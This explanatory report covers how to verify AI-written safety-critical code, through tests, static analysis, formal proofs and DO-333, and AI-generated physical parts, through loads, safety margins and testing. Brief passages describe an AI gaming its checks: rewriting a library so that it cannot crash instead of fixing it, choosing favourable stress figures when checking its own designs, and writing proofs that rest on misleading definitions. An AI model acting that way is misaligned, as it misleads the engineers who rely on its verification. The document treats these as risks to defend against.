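If a generator's track record is weak evidence about its next program, engineers can check the program itself with tests, static analysis and formal proof. A proof can cover every input the program may receive, and AI has recently made proofs much easier to write. But a proof shows only that the program meets a written specification. Engineers still have to get that specification right, and they need other evidence about timing and hardware.

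### How good AI-written code is

There is little published evidence about AI-written safety-critical code, and much of it measures compliance with coding rules rather than whether the code works. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write 822 functions (574 in C and 248 in C++) from the production software of AUMOVIO, a car-parts supplier. The models received each function's requirements and AUMOVIO's coding and architecture rules. A pattern-matching program then counted violations, and the table shows the average number per function.

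| Author | C, coding | C, architecture | C++, coding | C++, architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on AUMOVIO code | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on AUMOVIO code without near-duplicates | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

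Every model broke fewer rules in C than the engineers, but the researchers do not conclude that the AI code was better. The models checked almost every pointer before using it. Engineers often leave out such a check because another part of the program has already made it, and the pattern matcher counts the omission as a violation. Repeating the checks uses memory and makes it harder to predict how long the code will run. In C++, where more of the rules concerned AUMOVIO's own conventions, the engineers had the fewest coding violations.

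The study gives no pass rate, because the researchers did not compile the functions or test them against their requirements. All three models were also more than a year old by October 2026. In a two-week trial with nine AUMOVIO developers, one said the assistant's code always followed the rules, and five said it did most of the time.

*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) checked AI-written code against MISRA C++, a set of rules for critical software. According to a summary by Zinovyeva and colleagues, none of the models, which included ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Copilot, produced compliant code by default.

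*Generating Automotive Code* (2025) tested three AI-written functions for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one in front. All three had already passed automatic checks. In simulations with a randomly moving lead car, they kept a gap of about 10 metres and never braked harder than the limit of 5 m/s². Even if the three had been a random sample, these results would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 63% of such functions are faulty.

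In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a larger test in which they gave off-the-shelf models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust with the Verus proof tool, and 27% in Lean. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best ones can do in December 2026. None of the studies measured how often AI-written flight software has a dangerous fault.

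### What tests and static analysis can find

Suppose an AI generator writes a version of the valve function that calculates the command as well as limiting it. The function multiplies a gain (0 to 200) by an error (−200 to 200), the difference between the desired and measured flow. It then raises any negative command to 0 and lowers any command above 10,000 to 10,000. Commands are in hundredths of a per cent, so 10,000 opens the valve fully.

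The code stores the product in a signed 16-bit number, which can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. If the gain and the error are both 200, the product should be 40,000. That does not fit, and on a typical processor it wraps around to

40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536.

The function raises this negative command to 0, so the valve closes when it should open fully. With an error of −200, the product of −40,000 wraps to 25,536, which the function lowers to 10,000, so the valve opens fully when it should close.

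Of the 80,601 combinations of whole-number gains and errors, 1,458 (about 1.8%) cause this fault. A hundred random tests would have about a 16% chance of missing it. An experienced tester would try the largest gain with the largest error and find it immediately.

A computer could also test all 80,601 combinations in well under a second, which would be as conclusive as a proof for this function. But exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. A function with two 32-bit inputs has about 18 billion billion combinations, and a computer running a billion tests per second would need about 585 years to test them all.

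Static analysis examines code without running it. The simplest tools look for suspicious patterns, as AUMOVIO's rule checker does. More powerful ones calculate the range of values each variable can have. For the valve function, such a tool would multiply the input ranges, find that the product can lie between −40,000 and 40,000, and warn that it may not fit in 16 bits.

The best static analysers are sound, which means that they never miss a defect of the kind they check for. They raise false alarms as a result. Suppose another part of the program lowers the gain to 100 whenever the error exceeds 100 in either direction. The product can then never exceed 20,000, but an analyser that tracks each variable separately does not use that relationship and still warns that the product could reach 40,000. An engineer has to investigate the warning, or prove that the overflow can't happen.

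### Proving the valve function

A formal proof shows that a program meets a written specification for all permitted inputs. The specification has two main parts. Preconditions state what must be true when the function starts, and postconditions state what must be true when it finishes. For the valve function, an engineer might write:

- **Precondition:** The gain is between 0 and 200, and the error is between −200 and 200.
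- **Postcondition:** The result is between 0 and 10,000.

A tool turns the code and the specification into proof obligations, which are mathematical statements that must all be true if the program is correct. Many tools also add obligations that nobody asked for, such as that no calculation overflows. Here the tool would have to prove that

−32,768 ≤ gain × error ≤ 32,767

for every permitted gain and error. The statement is false, so the proof fails, and a good tool reports a counterexample such as a gain of 200 and an error of 200.

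The extra obligation matters because an engineer who proved only the postcondition would have missed the fault. Even when the product wraps to −25,536, the function returns 0, which meets the postcondition because it is between 0 and 10,000.

The generator could fix the code by storing the product in a 32-bit number, which can hold values up to about 2.1 billion, or the engineer could change the precondition to allow gains only up to 163, since 163 × 200 is 32,600. Someone would then have to prove, for the changed precondition, that no part of the program calls the function with a larger gain. A formal precondition on the unprotected variables in the Ariane 5 software would have required someone to prove again, for the new rocket's trajectory, that the values could not grow too large.

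A proof can fail even when the code is correct. For a program with a loop, the verification tool usually needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it, and the proof may fail if nobody supplies a suitable one. Experts used to spend a long time finding invariants and intermediate proof steps, but AI models now do much of this work.

### Why the author of a proof matters less

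In proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof writing an ideal job for language models, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof and the model can try again. Repeated attempts can get a faulty result past a check that sometimes misses faults, but a correct kernel never accepts an invalid proof, so an accepted proof is just as reliable after a thousand failed attempts.

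Proof checkers are programs, so they can have bugs too. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for use inside the Linux kernel and proves it sound. That proof relies on assumptions about how a real compiler and real memory behave, so Keel's developers also tested the checker. They randomly altered proofs and gave about 64 million of them to both Keel and an existing checker called BCF. The test exposed five bugs in BCF, two of which no other method had found. Keel did not crash or hang.

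A proof can also be valid but prove the wrong statement. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* provides seven short Lean files that all build, although five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and another treats 1 as a prime number. Stricter automatic checks catch some of the tricks, but three files pass every check, including those run by a second, independent checker. The proofs in these three files are valid for misleading definitions, so only a person who reads the definitions will notice the problem.

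Proof therefore moves the reviewer's work from the program to the specification and the other parts that everyone has to trust. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code library behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor works. At 150 lines an hour, a reviewer could read those 26,000 lines in about 173 hours, while reading the proofs would take more than 43,000 hours.

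### The credit DO-333 gives for proof

DO-333, published in 2011, is the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods. It allows a team to use proof to meet objectives that it would otherwise meet by review or testing. To do so, the team must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify that the method is sound, and state and justify all its assumptions.

A team that replaces tests with proofs can't measure structural coverage in the usual way, because no test has run the code. DO-333 instead asks it to show that:

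- the proofs cover each requirement completely;
- the set of requirements is complete;
- the code has no unintended flows of data;
- the code contains nothing superfluous.

The second item is especially useful for AI-generated code, because proving that the code meets its stated requirements would not reveal a missing one. DO-333 still requires some tests on the actual computer. To get credit for the executable program, a team that proves properties of the source code must also show that compilation preserves them.

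Before DO-333 existed, Airbus had already used proof instead of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time, for some of the A380's software. Many teams combine proof and testing. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes academic work in which formal verification helped show that the source code was accurate and verifiable, while tests provided the structural coverage for Level B.

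Under DO-333, it does not matter who wrote a proof. By the logic of tool qualification, an AI model that writes proofs would presumably not need to be qualified if a trusted checker accepts or rejects each one. The team would have to qualify the checker if they relied on its verdict in place of other verification.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proving code correct used to take so much work that it was done only for small, important programs. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). It took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, finished showing that seL4 prevents unauthorised programs from learning information when it runs on AArch64, a common type of 64-bit Arm processor.

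Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October, describes a project with the verification company Theorem that covered 123 open-source libraries. It took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which are short programs that feed a library random data to try to make it crash. The project worked in four steps:

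1. A compiler combined each library and its fuzz test into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors.
2. Software automatically generated the specification, which was that the program finishes normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
3. Claude wrote a proof, and Rocq's kernel checked it.
4. If Claude found a bug, it changed the library and then had to prove the new version.

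The result was proofs for 239 fuzz tests, with a typical proof running to about 600,000 lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs, including some that need inputs of tens of megabytes to trigger and that ordinary fuzzing would probably never reach. To stop Claude from rewriting a program so that it could not crash, the developers penalised changes to the libraries and recorded every one.

The guarantees cover only single-threaded programs with all their libraries built in, and they assume a particular model of the processor and of Linux. For some programs, Anthropic also published specifications that Claude could not prove. The comparison with seL4 is loose because most of these proofs show that a program does not crash, while the seL4 proofs show that the kernel does what its specification requires.

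*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) points out a more serious limit. A fuzz test usually calls a library in one fixed way, so a proof based on it covers only that use. In one example, a library reads data in pieces. Its fuzz test opens the data, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it, and a proof shows that this sequence never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes. But if another program opens a 64-byte block and reads 40 bytes twice, which the library is supposed to allow, the second read continues 16 bytes past the end of the data. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover a second read.

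Lim and colleagues propose tests that can make any permitted sequence of calls to a library, so that a proof would cover every program that uses the library properly. They used AI agents to write such tests for 29 libraries and checked them by hand. These tests are harder to prove because the sequences can be arbitrarily long. They published the tests as a challenge for others.

AI agents have also proved more demanding properties. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports on proofs for xv6, a small teaching operating system. The project took 102 days, and agents wrote nearly 1.27 million lines of the Rocq code. This is a closer comparison to seL4, although 102 calendar days can't be compared directly with seL4's 20 person-years. The result again depends on whether the main theorem is stated correctly, so the researchers measured how many lines of definitions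 a reader would need to check.

### When the specification is wrong

Suppose the generator corrects the overflow in the valve function and proves that the new version meets its postcondition, which allows any result up to 10,000. The system requirement limits the valve to 8,000, or 80% of full opening, because opening it further would damage it. Whoever wrote the postcondition mistakenly used the full range of the signal, so the proof is valid but the function can still damage the valve. If the engineer corrects the limit to 8,000, the proof will fail until the generator also corrects the code. But no proof about the code will reveal that the pipe downstream can handle only 6,000.

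A specification can also be too weak. A function that always returns 0 satisfies the postcondition but never opens the valve. A stronger postcondition would require the result to equal the exact product of gain and error, limited to the range from 0 to 8,000.

A proof is vacuous when its preconditions contradict each other. For example, one precondition might limit the error to between −200 and 200, while another, written in different units, requires it to be at least 1,000. No input satisfies both, so any claim about all permitted inputs is true, however bad the code is.

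These mistakes are more likely to go undetected if an AI model writes both the specification and the program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Opus 5.5 to turn existing software into a formal model, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer sells verification services, consider this an excellent way to find bugs but not evidence that the software is correct. They argue that the hard part is now writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. A model that derives the specification from the code may copy the code's mistakes, and a model that derives both from the same requirement may misread the requirement both times.

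Engineers can test a specification before they rely on it. For the valve function, they could:

- work out a few answers by hand, such as 8,000 for a gain and an error of 200, and check that the specification allows only those answers;
- find at least one input that satisfies all the preconditions, which rules out a vacuous proof;
- change the limit in the code from 8,000 to 9,000 and confirm that the proof now fails.

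A person who did not write the code should also compare the specification with the system requirements. For Signal, Chaudhuri and colleagues had one AI agent write the specifications under human guidance, then required other agents to prove exactly the approved version.

Real-world testing can reveal differences that a proof leaves out. In the Anthropic project, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of Python's behavior. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the developers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. That is impressive for ordinary software, but an engineer who wanted to use such an interpreter in an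 aircraft would have to decide whether each of the roughly 850 differences mattered.

### Compilers, timing and hardware

A proof about source code does not cover the compiler, which might turn a correct program into faulty machine code. Engineers can use a compiler that has itself been proved correct, such as CompCert, or they can prove the machine code directly, as the Anthropic and Signal projects did. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers. Proving the machine code works with any programming language or compiler, but engineers then have to trust a mathematical model of the processor, and x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V.

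Most such proofs do not show how long a program takes. The proofs for the 123 libraries show that each program eventually finishes, but a valve controller might have to respond every 10 milliseconds. If the AI generator adds a loop that tries to read a faulty sensor up to 50 times, at 0.3 milliseconds per attempt, the function might always return the correct command but take 15 milliseconds to do so. DO-178C requires a separate analysis of the worst-case running time, and the extra checks that AI models tend to add can make that analysis harder.

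Proofs also assume that the hardware works. If radiation flips a single bit in memory, a command of 8,000 can become 16,192. Proving the program correct does not prevent this, so engineers use measures such as error-correcting memory and duplicate computers. They also have to make sure the proof's preconditions hold in service. A broken flow sensor could produce an error of 5,000, which the proof does not cover, so the program should check the reading before it calls the valve function.

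Multithreaded programs, which do several things at once, are even harder to verify. OpenNET lists multithreading among the risks that the Anthropic proofs do not cover. If one thread changes the gain while another is halfway through the multiplication, a proof that assumes a fixed gain no longer applies.

### Products and approvals

Companies have started to sell AI code generation together with proof. In November 2026, AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* announced GNAT Foundry, which combines AI-written code with proofs in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for verification. AdaCore claims that the product "proves every line", but the value of that claim depends on what the proofs cover. SPARK users may choose to prove only that a program has no run-time errors, such as overflow, or to prove that it meets a detailed specification. If they prove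 only the absence of run-time errors, every line of the valve function could pass with the limit still set to 10,000.

It is uncertain whether any authority has approved a safety-critical product whose maker disclosed that AI wrote some of its code. Approval files are mostly confidential, and a team that fully verifies AI-written code does not have to qualify the generator, so such an approval might never become public. The FAA's planned disclosure policy might eventually make these cases easier to count. The AUMOVIO trial took place on active production projects, but Zinovyeva and colleagues did not record whether any of the generated code went into a product. The programs in the large proof projects, such as a messaging library and a teaching operating system, did not need a safety authority's approval.

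## How far can AI-generated physical designs be verified by analysis and test?

Engineers cannot prove that a bracket will survive every load it may meet, although they can prove that a valve function meets its specification for every permitted input. Whether the bracket survives depends on the actual metal in the part and on forces that engineers have to estimate. They therefore combine calculations with tests and inspections of each design. These methods also work on AI-generated parts, but they depend on a complete list of loads and a realistic simulation.

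### How the design tools differ

The term "AI design" covers several kinds of software that go wrong in different ways. In one kind, topology optimisation, an engineer marks where the part must have material, such as around its bolt holes, and where it must not, then enters the loads. The program divides the remaining space into small cubes, estimates how much each one helps to carry the loads, and moves material to where it is most useful. After many rounds, the result often looks like bone or branches. Commercial "generative design" programs build on this method. McClelland (2022), an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, describes generative design as a layer on top of CAD and finite element analysis, not a replacement for them.

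In rule-based computational design, engineers write their own methods into a program, which then calculates a complete design from a few requirements. For a rocket engine, the program might start with the thrust and propellants and calculate the nozzle size, wall thickness and cooling channel paths.

Language models usually draw a part by writing a script. They can propose almost any kind of mechanism this way, but the method does not ensure that the part is strong or even that its pieces fit together.

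An optimiser designs only for the loads that someone entered. In a rule-based program, a faulty rule causes the same error in every design that uses it. A language model can misinterpret the request, choose the wrong loads or put a hole in the wrong place, so its designs need the widest range of checks.

### NASA's evolved structures

NASA calls its generatively designed parts "evolved structures". McClelland, in *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications*, explains how Goddard's engineers design and check them. Suppose a bracket has to hold two components of 5 and 10 kilograms during a launch. The engineer adds 20% for the bracket itself, which makes 18 kilograms. For preliminary design, Goddard assumes that hardware of this mass experiences about 32 times normal gravity, so the force is

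18 × 32 × 9.81 ≈ 5,650 newtons.

The engineer applies this force along each of three axes in turn, and the software looks for a shape that can handle all three cases.

The optimiser's cubes are too coarse to show high stresses near the bolts. Features smaller than about 1% of the model often disappear. If one component is more than ten times as heavy as another, the software sometimes leaves the lighter one's mount unconnected to the rest of the part. McClelland therefore requires a detailed finite element analysis before anyone makes the part. Specialists analyse flight parts further, including how they respond to vibration, and NASA also uses vibration tests, according to Create's *How NASA uses generative design to triple component strength*.

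In one comparison, NASA had a senior design engineer and AI software each design a bracket for part of the EXCITE telescope. Workshops then milled two brackets from the AI design and 3D printed a third. All three matched the finite element predictions and met their specifications.

In NASA's *Generative Design*, McClelland says that generatively designed parts can weigh up to two-thirds less than conventional ones and have stress factors almost ten times lower than parts designed by human experts. The stress comparison comes from analysis, so it does not show how often either kind of part fails in service. McClelland also warns that the algorithm sometimes makes structures too thin and still needs "a human eye".

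### LEAP 71's rocket engines

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, designs rocket engines with Noyron, a computational model in which its engineers have encoded physics and engineering methods. Noyron is closer to rule-based design than to a language model, though news reports often call it an AI. The company has test-fired several of its engines, which is much stronger evidence than a simulation. But most of the published results come from LEAP 71 itself, and some of its claims go beyond what the tests have shown.

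| Engine | Reported test result | Company claim or plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kN, kerosene | Produced its full thrust and completed a long burn | Noyron designed it without human help |
| 20 kN, methane, bell nozzle | Ran steadily at its target pressure and thrust | Combustion efficiency was above 93% |
| 200 kN, methane, aerospike | None at the time of the announcement | Manufacture was complete, with firing due later in 2026 |

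The first row comes from *LEAP 71's AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test*, the second from *LEAP 71 Tests Two 3D Printed Methane Rocket Engines in Weeks*, and the third from a March announcement by Aspire Space (2026), which plans to use the engine in a spacecraft.

According to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*, LEAP 71 fired about one engine a month for 18 months and deliberately made each design different. Varying the design is a better way to look for errors in Noyron, the software that generated the engines, than firing the same engine 18 times, but it provides less evidence about any single engine.

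Davies reports in TCT Magazine that LEAP 71 also says Noyron now delivers "first-time-right" kerosene thrusters. Outsiders would need the results of every firing, including any unsuccessful ones, to judge this claim. Even if 18 randomly chosen designs had all worked, outsiders could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 15% of such designs fail.

A successful firing also doesn't establish how long the engine will last. An engine could run perfectly for a minute and still crack on its twentieth start. NASA (2025) has a separate standard for the strength and life of liquid-fuelled engines, which covers fatigue and creep (the slow stretching of metal under load, usually at high temperature).

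### An AI-planned drive on Mars

Engineers checked Claude's routes for the Perseverance rover before use, in much the same way as they would check a physical part. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following routes that Claude had planned from orbital images and ground slope data. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

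The engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover. They checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The rover's drivers also compared the route with images taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen. These images showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers adjusted the route there. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did the earlier rover Spirit in 2009.

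Anthropic says only minor changes were necessary. The checks provided evidence about these two routes, but two successful drives are too few to show how often Claude would plan a dangerous one. The rover could also steer around obstacles between the planned points, whereas a bracket in use can't compensate for a design mistake.

### How well language models design parts

Mechanical designs are hard to grade automatically because many different shapes can do the same job. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) introduced a benchmark that simulates each design instead of comparing it with a reference answer. Two benchmarks from 2026 do the same for CAD models, and the table shows how many designs passed every check.

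| Benchmark | Models and method | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hephaestus-CCX, May | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, first attempt | 0 of 400 designs |
| Hephaestus-CCX, May | The same models, after one round of feedback | 1 of 400 designs |
| Hephaestus-CCX, May | GPT-5.5, after repeated feedback | 9 of 50 tasks |
| FunCADBench, October | GPT-6 Astra, with full feedback | 22 of 46 tasks |
| FunCADBench, October | Grok 4.6, with full feedback | 19 of 46 tasks |
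| FunCADBench, October | Grok 4.6, up to eight attempts and records of earlier ones | 36 of 46 tasks |

Hephaestus-CCX, the benchmark in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, has 50 tasks, one of which is to design the tubular frame of an off-road vehicle. The frame must survive impacts and a rollover, keep the stress in its tubes below 246.7 MPa, and bend no more than 25 millimetres near the driver's helmet. A frame might look almost identical to a good one and still have a tube that buckles at a quarter of its intended load.

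In the longest run, GPT-5.5 spent an average of 68 minutes on each task and met 60.5% of the requirements, but only 18% of its designs met all of them. The average share of requirements met is therefore a poor measure of whether a part is usable. In one successful repair, the model corrected the density and mass of a spacecraft panel but kept its outer shape much the same, so a picture would not have revealed the problem.

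*Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models could design mechanisms that move correctly, from clamps to mechanical alarm clocks. A gripper might fail, for example, by releasing an object in a position that prevents the next grasp. Giving the models simulation tools helped, and a full system of physical tests and diagnostic feedback helped more, raising GPT-6 Astra's score from 8 tasks to 22. In single attempts, the four models solved 34 of the 46 tasks between them. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, but solved only 5 of the 15 most complex tasks. All the models did worst on mechanisms that depend heavily on contact, such as those that lock, slide or release.

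These results are much better than those from May, but the two benchmarks test different things. Zhang and colleagues simulated rigid parts, which can't bend or break, so a winch that passed might still snap under its load. GPT-6 Astra also set up the final tests for every model's designs, including its own. A separate program determined the results, but a misunderstanding by Astra could affect both its own design and the test for it.

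### Calculating the bracket's margin

For a real part, the engineer starts with load cases, the situations the part has to survive. NASA's standard on spacecraft loads (2026) requires engineers to consider every critical stage of a structure's life, from assembly and transport to launch and landing, and every source of load in each stage. The limit load is the highest load they expect. In normal flight, the real load must have a 99.87% probability of staying within the limit load, estimated with 50% confidence.

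NASA also requires at least three rounds of load analysis, because changing a structure can change the loads on it. If an AI generator halves a bracket's weight, the bracket may vibrate at a different frequency and receive more force from the rocket than the engineer specified.

The engineer then uses finite element analysis to calculate the stress in the bracket. The result depends on the mesh, the set of small pieces the program divides the part into. To check the mesh, the engineer makes the pieces smaller until the result stops changing much. If the highest stress rises from 390 to 435 and then to 450 MPa, the last change is about 3%. McClelland describes settings that stop the refinement when the change falls below 5% or 10%. This check shows that the mesh is fine enough but doesn't test whether the loads are right.

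Some high stresses come from the simulation rather than the part. In one of McClelland's examples, the program treats a bolted surface as infinitely rigid and calculates a stress of 232.5 MPa beside it. One mesh element further away, the stress is 83 MPa, which McClelland considers generally acceptable to use instead. For an aluminium part with a strength of 290 MPa, the choice between these figures would decide whether the part passes. An AI generator that analyses its own designs could use the lower figure where the high stress is real, so a person or an independent program needs to check its choice.

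Finally, the engineer calculates the margin of safety, which NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) defines in a form equivalent to

margin = strength / (stress × safety factor) − 1.

The minimum safety factor for breaking a metal structure is 1.4. If the printed metal has a strength of 900 MPa and the limit load causes a stress of 450 MPa, the margin is

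900 / (450 × 1.4) − 1 ≈ 0.43.

Any margin of zero or more passes. Now suppose that tests show a 10% loss of strength because the printer left some surfaces rough. The usable strength falls to 810 MPa, and the margin becomes

810 / (450 × 1.4) − 1 ≈ 0.29.

The bracket still passes. However, NASA classes a printed metal part as having low structural demand only if this margin is at least 0.3 and the part meets several other criteria. The bracket's margin is slightly below 0.3, so it goes into a more demanding class.

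### The load case that nobody entered

Suppose that an astronaut may push off from the bracket while moving through the spacecraft, and that nobody put this on the list. The push causes a stress of 600 MPa, so the true margin is

810 / (600 × 1.4) − 1 ≈ −0.04.

The bracket fails the requirement. It would probably survive one push, because the stress of 600 MPa is below its strength of 810 MPa, but it no longer has the required reserve.

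No material qualification would have revealed the omission. The manufacturer could break thousands of specimens from dozens of powder lots and learn the metal's strength very precisely, but would learn nothing about what an astronaut might do. Even if every witness specimen gave a normal result, every bracket from the frozen process would have the same inadequate margin.

Tests of the complete bracket could also miss the problem if engineers take the test loads from the same incomplete list. They might load the bracket until the stress reaches 630 MPa, 1.4 times the expected 450 MPa, and it would pass. A proof test at 1.2 times the expected load would reach only 540 MPa, less than the stress from the astronaut's push.

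Optimisation can make it more dangerous to leave a load out of the specification. A conventional bracket may have extra metal that happens to resist a sideways push, but if no sideways load is specified, an optimiser may remove that metal because it doesn't help carry the specified loads. However, many of Goddard's structures need to be very stiff, and McClelland finds that this often leaves them with low stresses and plenty of spare strength.

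The best protection is to have someone other than the designer review the load list, preferably someone who knows how people will install and use the part. An AI model could help by comparing the list with those for similar parts. Engineers could also apply moderate forces in many directions to check the design for unexpected weaknesses.

### From small specimens to complete parts

The FAA recommends testing in stages, which engineers call a building block approach. They start with coupons, small standard specimens used to measure the basic strength of the metal. Next they test details, such as a thin wall or a surface where the printer's temporary supports were attached. Finally they test complete components. The early tests are cheaper, and their results help engineers avoid failures in the expensive ones.

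For the AI-generated bracket, a useful detail to test might be a rough junction where three thin struts meet. Engineers could reuse the coupon results for other designs made from the same metal by the same process, and perhaps the junction results for designs with similar junctions. They could not automatically reuse the results for the complete bracket, because a new arrangement of struts may carry the load differently.

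NASA has two main approaches to testing a complete metal structure. In the prototype approach, engineers build an extra copy that never flies and load it to 1.4 times the limit load. This shows directly that the design can withstand the full required load. In the protoflight approach, they test the flight structure itself to 1.2 times the limit load. They have to design it with a larger margin against permanent deformation, and the test does not directly show how much more load would break it.

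A proof test checks an individual part for bad workmanship or material. NASA considers it adequate at a given place only if the stress there exceeds the stress in service by the required factor. This can be difficult in a branching shape. For example, pulling a bracket upwards might load four of its struts heavily and leave two almost unstressed, so a serious flaw in those two could go undetected. Engineers may need to pull in several directions or inspect those struts separately.

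Fatigue takes many load cycles to appear. For well-understood materials, NASA requires engineers to show that a structure could last at least four times its expected service life. For a bracket that will undergo 10,000 cycles in service, they must therefore show that it could last at least 40,000.

Monitoring in service can then reveal wrong assumptions. A strain gauge on the bracket, for example, could record the astronaut's push even though nobody had predicted it. NASA wants engineers to use flight data as much as possible when they estimate loads for later spacecraft. Monitoring helps the first spacecraft only if the part survives long enough for someone to act, and nobody can replace a bracket on most satellites.

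### When a simulation can replace a test

Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* describes certification by analysis as replacing some tests with virtual assessments. This approach would be especially useful with AI generators, which can produce new designs much faster than a laboratory can test them.

Engineers need to verify and validate the simulation itself before they can rely on it. In NASA's usage, verifying a model means checking that it matches the drawings, and validating it means checking that it predicts real-world behavior. For example, a model could have every dimension right and still be wrong about how firmly the bolts hold a bracket.

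To validate a strength model, engineers attach sensors to a test part and compare the readings with the model's predictions. NASA wants this comparison to cover the entire load range, because a structure may respond differently at high loads. Suppose the model predicts a strain of 0.10% in a bracket and the sensor reads 0.12%. The engineers might find that the bolts in the model were too stiff and correct them. The corrected model would then match the test, but this would be weak evidence of its accuracy because the engineers had used the same test to correct it. A correct prediction for a second bracket, made before its test, would be much more convincing.

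NASA generally expects both analysis and a strength test, but it may accept analysis alone for metal structures. The project has to justify this and get approval. NASA gives three examples of a possible justification:

- The structure is simple, its loads are well known, and engineers can easily work out how it carries them.
- It closely resembles an earlier structure that passed its tests and matched the predictions, and the manufacturer has kept the same level of process control.
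- Engineers have tested the parts that are hardest to analyse, and the results matched the model.

An unusual AI-generated shape will often not fit the first two descriptions, because it may have many struts that share the load and may not look much like any earlier part. The third is more promising, because engineers could build and test the most complicated junctions separately.

Projects that skip the test generally need a larger safety factor, although NASA warns that a larger factor is not enough by itself. For one pressure condition in crewed modules, NASA raises the factor from 1.5 to 2.0 if engineers rely only on analysis. If a project had to use 2.0 for the rough-surfaced bracket, its margin would be

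810 / (450 × 2.0) − 1 = −0.10,

even without the astronaut's push. The company would then have to make the bracket stronger or test it.

For a family of similar brackets, the company could gather evidence about the simulation instead of the generator. It might test 12 brackets, including the thinnest, the longest and the most heavily loaded, and compare each result with a prediction made beforehand. If the predictions were accurate, it could ask to accept later brackets by analysis, provided they stayed within the same limits of thickness, length and load. The tests would remain valid if the AI generator changed, because the simulation would stay the same. The company would still need to test some of the generator's most heavily optimised designs, since these are the most likely to pass analysis only because of an error in the simulation.

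### Shapes that are hard to inspect

An inspector can easily measure the flat faces and round holes of a conventional bracket, but an evolved structure may have curved struts whose thickness changes continuously. McClelland recommends keeping flat surfaces where the part joins others, because these surfaces need the tightest tolerances and give the inspector fixed reference points.

The curved areas usually need less precision because they don't touch anything. McClelland suggests a tolerance of 0.020 inches (about half a millimetre) and asks inspectors to check at least the position and size of every strut. These checks are mainly meant to catch gross errors, such as a workshop using the wrong CAD file. For more certainty, engineers can scan the whole part, turn the scan back into a CAD model and repeat the stress analysis on the shape the workshop actually made.

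A surface scan can't find a pore inside a printed strut. Inspectors may need computed tomography (CT), which builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays, or another method for finding internal flaws. Under NASA's rules, a part is high-risk if neither inspection nor a proof test can cover it completely, as with the hollow bracket.

Designers can make inspection a requirement from the start. McClelland already tells engineers to reserve space for tools and for inspecting glued joints. A company could also reserve space for an inspection probe, forbid closed cavities or set a minimum strut thickness. These requirements might make the bracket heavier, but without them, an optimiser set up only for weight and stress may leave no room for inspection.

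### Why a physical part has no complete proof

For a physical design, the closest equivalent to a proof is an analysis that covers many loads at once. If a bracket's stress doubles whenever the force doubles, three simulations, each applying a force at the same point but along a different axis, are enough to calculate the stress from a force of any size and direction at that point. An engineer can then find the worst direction without simulating thousands of cases. Mathematicians can also sometimes prove a limit on how far a simulation's answer can be from the exact solution of its equations.

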